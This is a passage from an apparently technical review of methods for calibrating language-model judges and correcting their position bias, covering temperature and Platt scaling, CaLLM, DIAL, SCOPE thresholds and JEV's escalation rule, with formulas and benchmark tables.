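| Yes or no | 25 | 0.47 | 0.154 | 0.068 |
| Average of the four | | | 0.143 | 0.073 |

Almost a third of the fall in the average comes from the 25 yes-or-no questions, whose original ECE was within the range expected by chance. The evidence of improvement is much stronger for questions with eleven or more options.

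Random splits make these results look better than they should, because the same language model wrote the questions used for fitting and for testing. Khan and Misri also fitted the temperatures on six of their seven question sets and tested them on the seventh, which gave an average ECE of 0.099. The correction helped 31 of 33 versions of Laya with random splits, but only 21 when a whole set was left out.

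The best method depends on the number of labels. Temperature scaling reached an average ECE of 0.089 with ten labelled questions per group, and more labels helped little. Platt scaling did better from about 40 questions per group and reached 0.046 with 320. Laya was choosing among options in these tests, not judging pairs of answers, so the number of labels at which Platt scaling becomes better may differ for a judge.

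### CaLLM: correcting errors that vary by group

A judge may need different corrections for long and short answers, or for answers from its own model family. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats such biases as miscalibration within groups. Let $p$ be the judge's probability that people prefer the first answer, and let $Y$ be 1 if they do. The judge's bias on a group $g$ is its largest average error in any band $I$ of probabilities:

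$$\max_I \bigl|E[\,Y-p \mid \text{pair in } g,\ p\in I\,]\bigr|.$$

A judge is *multicalibrated* if its calibration errors are small in many overlapping groups at once. The paper's method, CaLLM, uses labelled pairs to fit a correction based on the judge's probability and an embedding of the text (a list of numbers that represents its content). Multicalibration procedures typically search for a pattern in these inputs that predicts the remaining error, adjust the probabilities to reduce that error, and repeat.

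The paper proves that the correction limits the bias on a group the analyst didn't name in advance if the embedding captures the pattern of the judge's errors there. If the embedding misses both the group and the errors, the bias can remain in full. A known bias should therefore be an explicit input to the correction. For position bias, that input is which answer came first.

For a named group, the bound is

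$$\frac{\alpha\sqrt{E[\,g\,p(1-p)\,]}}{P(\text{pair in } g,\ p\in I)},$$

where $g$ is 1 for pairs in the group and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the tolerance that the correction achieves. With $\alpha=0.02$ and a probability of 0.8 on every pair in the group, the bound is 0.025 for a group with 10% of the pairs and 0.08 for one with 1%. The guarantee is weakest for rare groups, which are also the hardest to check.

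On five benchmarks of human preferences, CaLLM reduced multicalibration error on both named and unnamed groups and improved the judges' predictions. Like Platt scaling with an intercept, it can change verdicts. The paper includes a proof that accuracy rises if the corrected judge's confidence in its changed verdicts outweighs the remaining calibration error.

### DIAL: estimating order effects and human preference together

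A judge can still disagree with people after its position bias is removed. DIAL, the method by Cai and colleagues, handles both problems in one model. It uses the log-odds model of position bias introduced earlier, but defines the content preference as the difference between the two items' scores. Each item, such as a chatbot on a leaderboard, has a score from each judge $k$.

The model can estimate the position bias $b_k$ even if no pair appears in both orders. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, seeing the first-named item first each time. Adding the three log-odds cancels all the scores and leaves $3b_k$.

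People's preferences follow the same kind of model without the order term. DIAL assumes that the human scores are a weighted combination of a few patterns in the judges' scores, namely their shared preference and the main ways in which they disagree. The fit minimises

$$\text{log loss on human comparisons} + \lambda\times\text{log loss on judge comparisons},$$

and the researchers choose $\lambda$ by how well the fit predicts human comparisons that it has not seen.

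This requires fewer human labels because only a few weights have to be estimated from them. With $N$ items and $n$ human comparisons, estimating every score from human data alone adds about $(N-1)/2n$ to the expected log loss on a new comparison. Estimating $d$ weights adds about $d/2n$. For 50 items and 500 human comparisons, the added loss is about 0.049 when estimating every score and 0.001 when estimating one weight.

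The saving disappears if human preferences don't fit the judges' patterns. If this mismatch by itself adds 0.01 to the log loss, using only human data works better after about 2,400 comparisons. This is why DIAL adjusts $\lambda$ instead of always relying on the judges.

Cai and colleagues tested DIAL on three human-preference benchmarks with more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models, all collected in both orders. They report that DIAL needed few human labels to produce rankings close to people's, and that the results changed little when one order was more common than the other. DIAL is better suited to ranking a fixed set of systems than to judging unrelated pairs, because it needs items that appear in several comparisons. It also assumes that each judge's position bias is the same on every pair.

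### SCOPE: choosing a threshold without calibrated probabilities

A user who only wants to accept reliable verdicts may not need recalibration. With a target error rate of 10%, Khan and Misri could accept 6.9% of answers using a single threshold on Laya's original probabilities. Recalibrating the probabilities raised that to 46.3%, but using a separate threshold for each question type on the original probabilities raised it to 45.4%, with a similar error rate.

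SCOPE, by Badshah and colleagues, chooses a threshold directly from labelled pairs. It ranks verdicts by the entropy of the order-averaged probability, which falls as confidence rises, so a limit on entropy is the same as a minimum confidence. Let $E_i$ be 1 if verdict $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. For a target error rate $\alpha$, SCOPE picks the most permissive threshold for which

$$\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}}(E_i-\alpha)\le -1.$$

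A threshold that accepts $m$ labelled verdicts, $k$ of them wrong, passes if $(k+1)/m\le\alpha$. The rule adds one imaginary error as a safety margin. At a 10% target, a threshold that accepts 100 verdicts passes with nine errors and fails with ten. If no threshold passes, SCOPE accepts nothing.

Only the ranking of the verdicts matters. Temperature scaling the averaged probabilities first would move the threshold but leave the accepted verdicts the same.

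Badshah and colleagues state that the error rate among accepted new verdicts is then at most $\alpha$ if the labelled and new pairs are *exchangeable*, for example if both are drawn at random from one pool. Exchangeability isn't quite enough, because the proof treats the threshold as if it depended equally on the labelled pairs and the new one, but SCOPE computes it from the labelled pairs alone. Suppose a judge is wrong 30% of the time and its confidence is unrelated to its errors. The ten most confident labelled verdicts will all be right in about 3% of samples, and in those samples SCOPE will accept some new verdicts, 30% of which will be wrong. The bound is more plausible when the judge's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones well and the labelled sample is large.

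Badshah and colleagues set the threshold for accepting verdicts on 1,000 labelled pairs and tested it on another 1,000, repeating this over 1,000 random splits. With a target error rate of 10%, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge on every main benchmark. The table gives the share of verdicts accepted.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
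|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

Taking the one-order probabilities at face value, with a threshold of 0.9, gave error rates of 18–25% on MT-Bench.

A threshold tuned on probabilities from a single presentation order, without the safety margin, accepted only 10.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's MT-Bench verdicts, less than half the share that SCOPE accepted. The margin only makes SCOPE's rule stricter, so its higher acceptance must come from the averaged probabilities, which rank this judge's verdicts better.

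SCOPE works with few labels, but accepts fewer verdicts. For Llama on MT-Bench, it accepted 36% of verdicts with 50 labelled pairs, 50% with 200 and 55% with 1,000. Wrong labels reduce acceptance more. Reversing 10% of the labels used to set the threshold cut the share accepted for Llama on RewardBench from 93% to 14%. With that many wrong labels, even a perfect judge appears to exceed a 10% error target about half the time.

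The assumption that new pairs resemble the labelled ones also matters in practice. Thresholds set on RewardBench gave error rates of 15–20% on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, where the judges are less accurate. Thresholds set on those two benchmarks gave error rates of only 3.5–6.7% on RewardBench, but rejected many verdicts that would have met the target.

### JEV's escalation threshold

Li and colleagues use a threshold to decide which of JEV's pairs to send to GPT-6. They limit how much accuracy the combination may lose compared with using GPT-6 on every pair, rather than bounding the error rate, so an error that both judges would make doesn't count as a loss.

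For each labelled pair, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the combination is right, −1 if only GPT-6 is right, and 0 otherwise. Their safer rule accepts as many JEV verdicts as possible while keeping

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02,$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of $d_i$. This requires even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points. In repeated simulations, a simpler rule that required only $\bar d\ge-0.02$ lost more than two points in 40–50% of cases. The safer rule did so in about 5% of cases with roughly 100 labels.

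The first two rows below use a threshold from the simpler rule. The last two come from a live test of the safer rule on two new sets of pairs: PPE (correct and incorrect answers to exam-style tasks) and a second part of JudgeBench. JEV's accuracy is calculated from averaged probabilities.

| Held-out pairs | Threshold | JEV | Combination | GPT-6 | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
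| RewardBench, 1,340 | 0.90 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 | 0.90 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, 400 | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, new part, 170 | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

Combining JEV with GPT-6 can beat GPT-6 alone on RewardBench because the two judges make different mistakes. Where JEV is weak, the rule sends most pairs to GPT-6, which preserves accuracy but saves little money.

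Averaging over both orders added little here. With a threshold of 0.9 on all 4,850 public items, the combination kept 100.2% of GPT-6's accuracy whether JEV read one order or two. It cost 31% as much as GPT-6 with one order and 33% with two. This comparison understates any effect of averaging, because 3,000 of the items are single HaluEval answers with no order to reverse. On JudgeBench, averaging raised the share of GPT-6's accuracy retained from 98.2% to 99.1% and added an amount equal to 4% of GPT-6's cost.

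Averaging helps JEV little because almost all its flips had a confidence below 0.9 in the first order, so GPT-6 would have judged those pairs anyway. Averaging would matter more for a judge such as Qwen3.5, which made most of its flips at 0.9 or above. Those verdicts would pass a threshold of 0.9 in one order, but with averaged probabilities they would fall below it and the pairs would go to the stronger judge.
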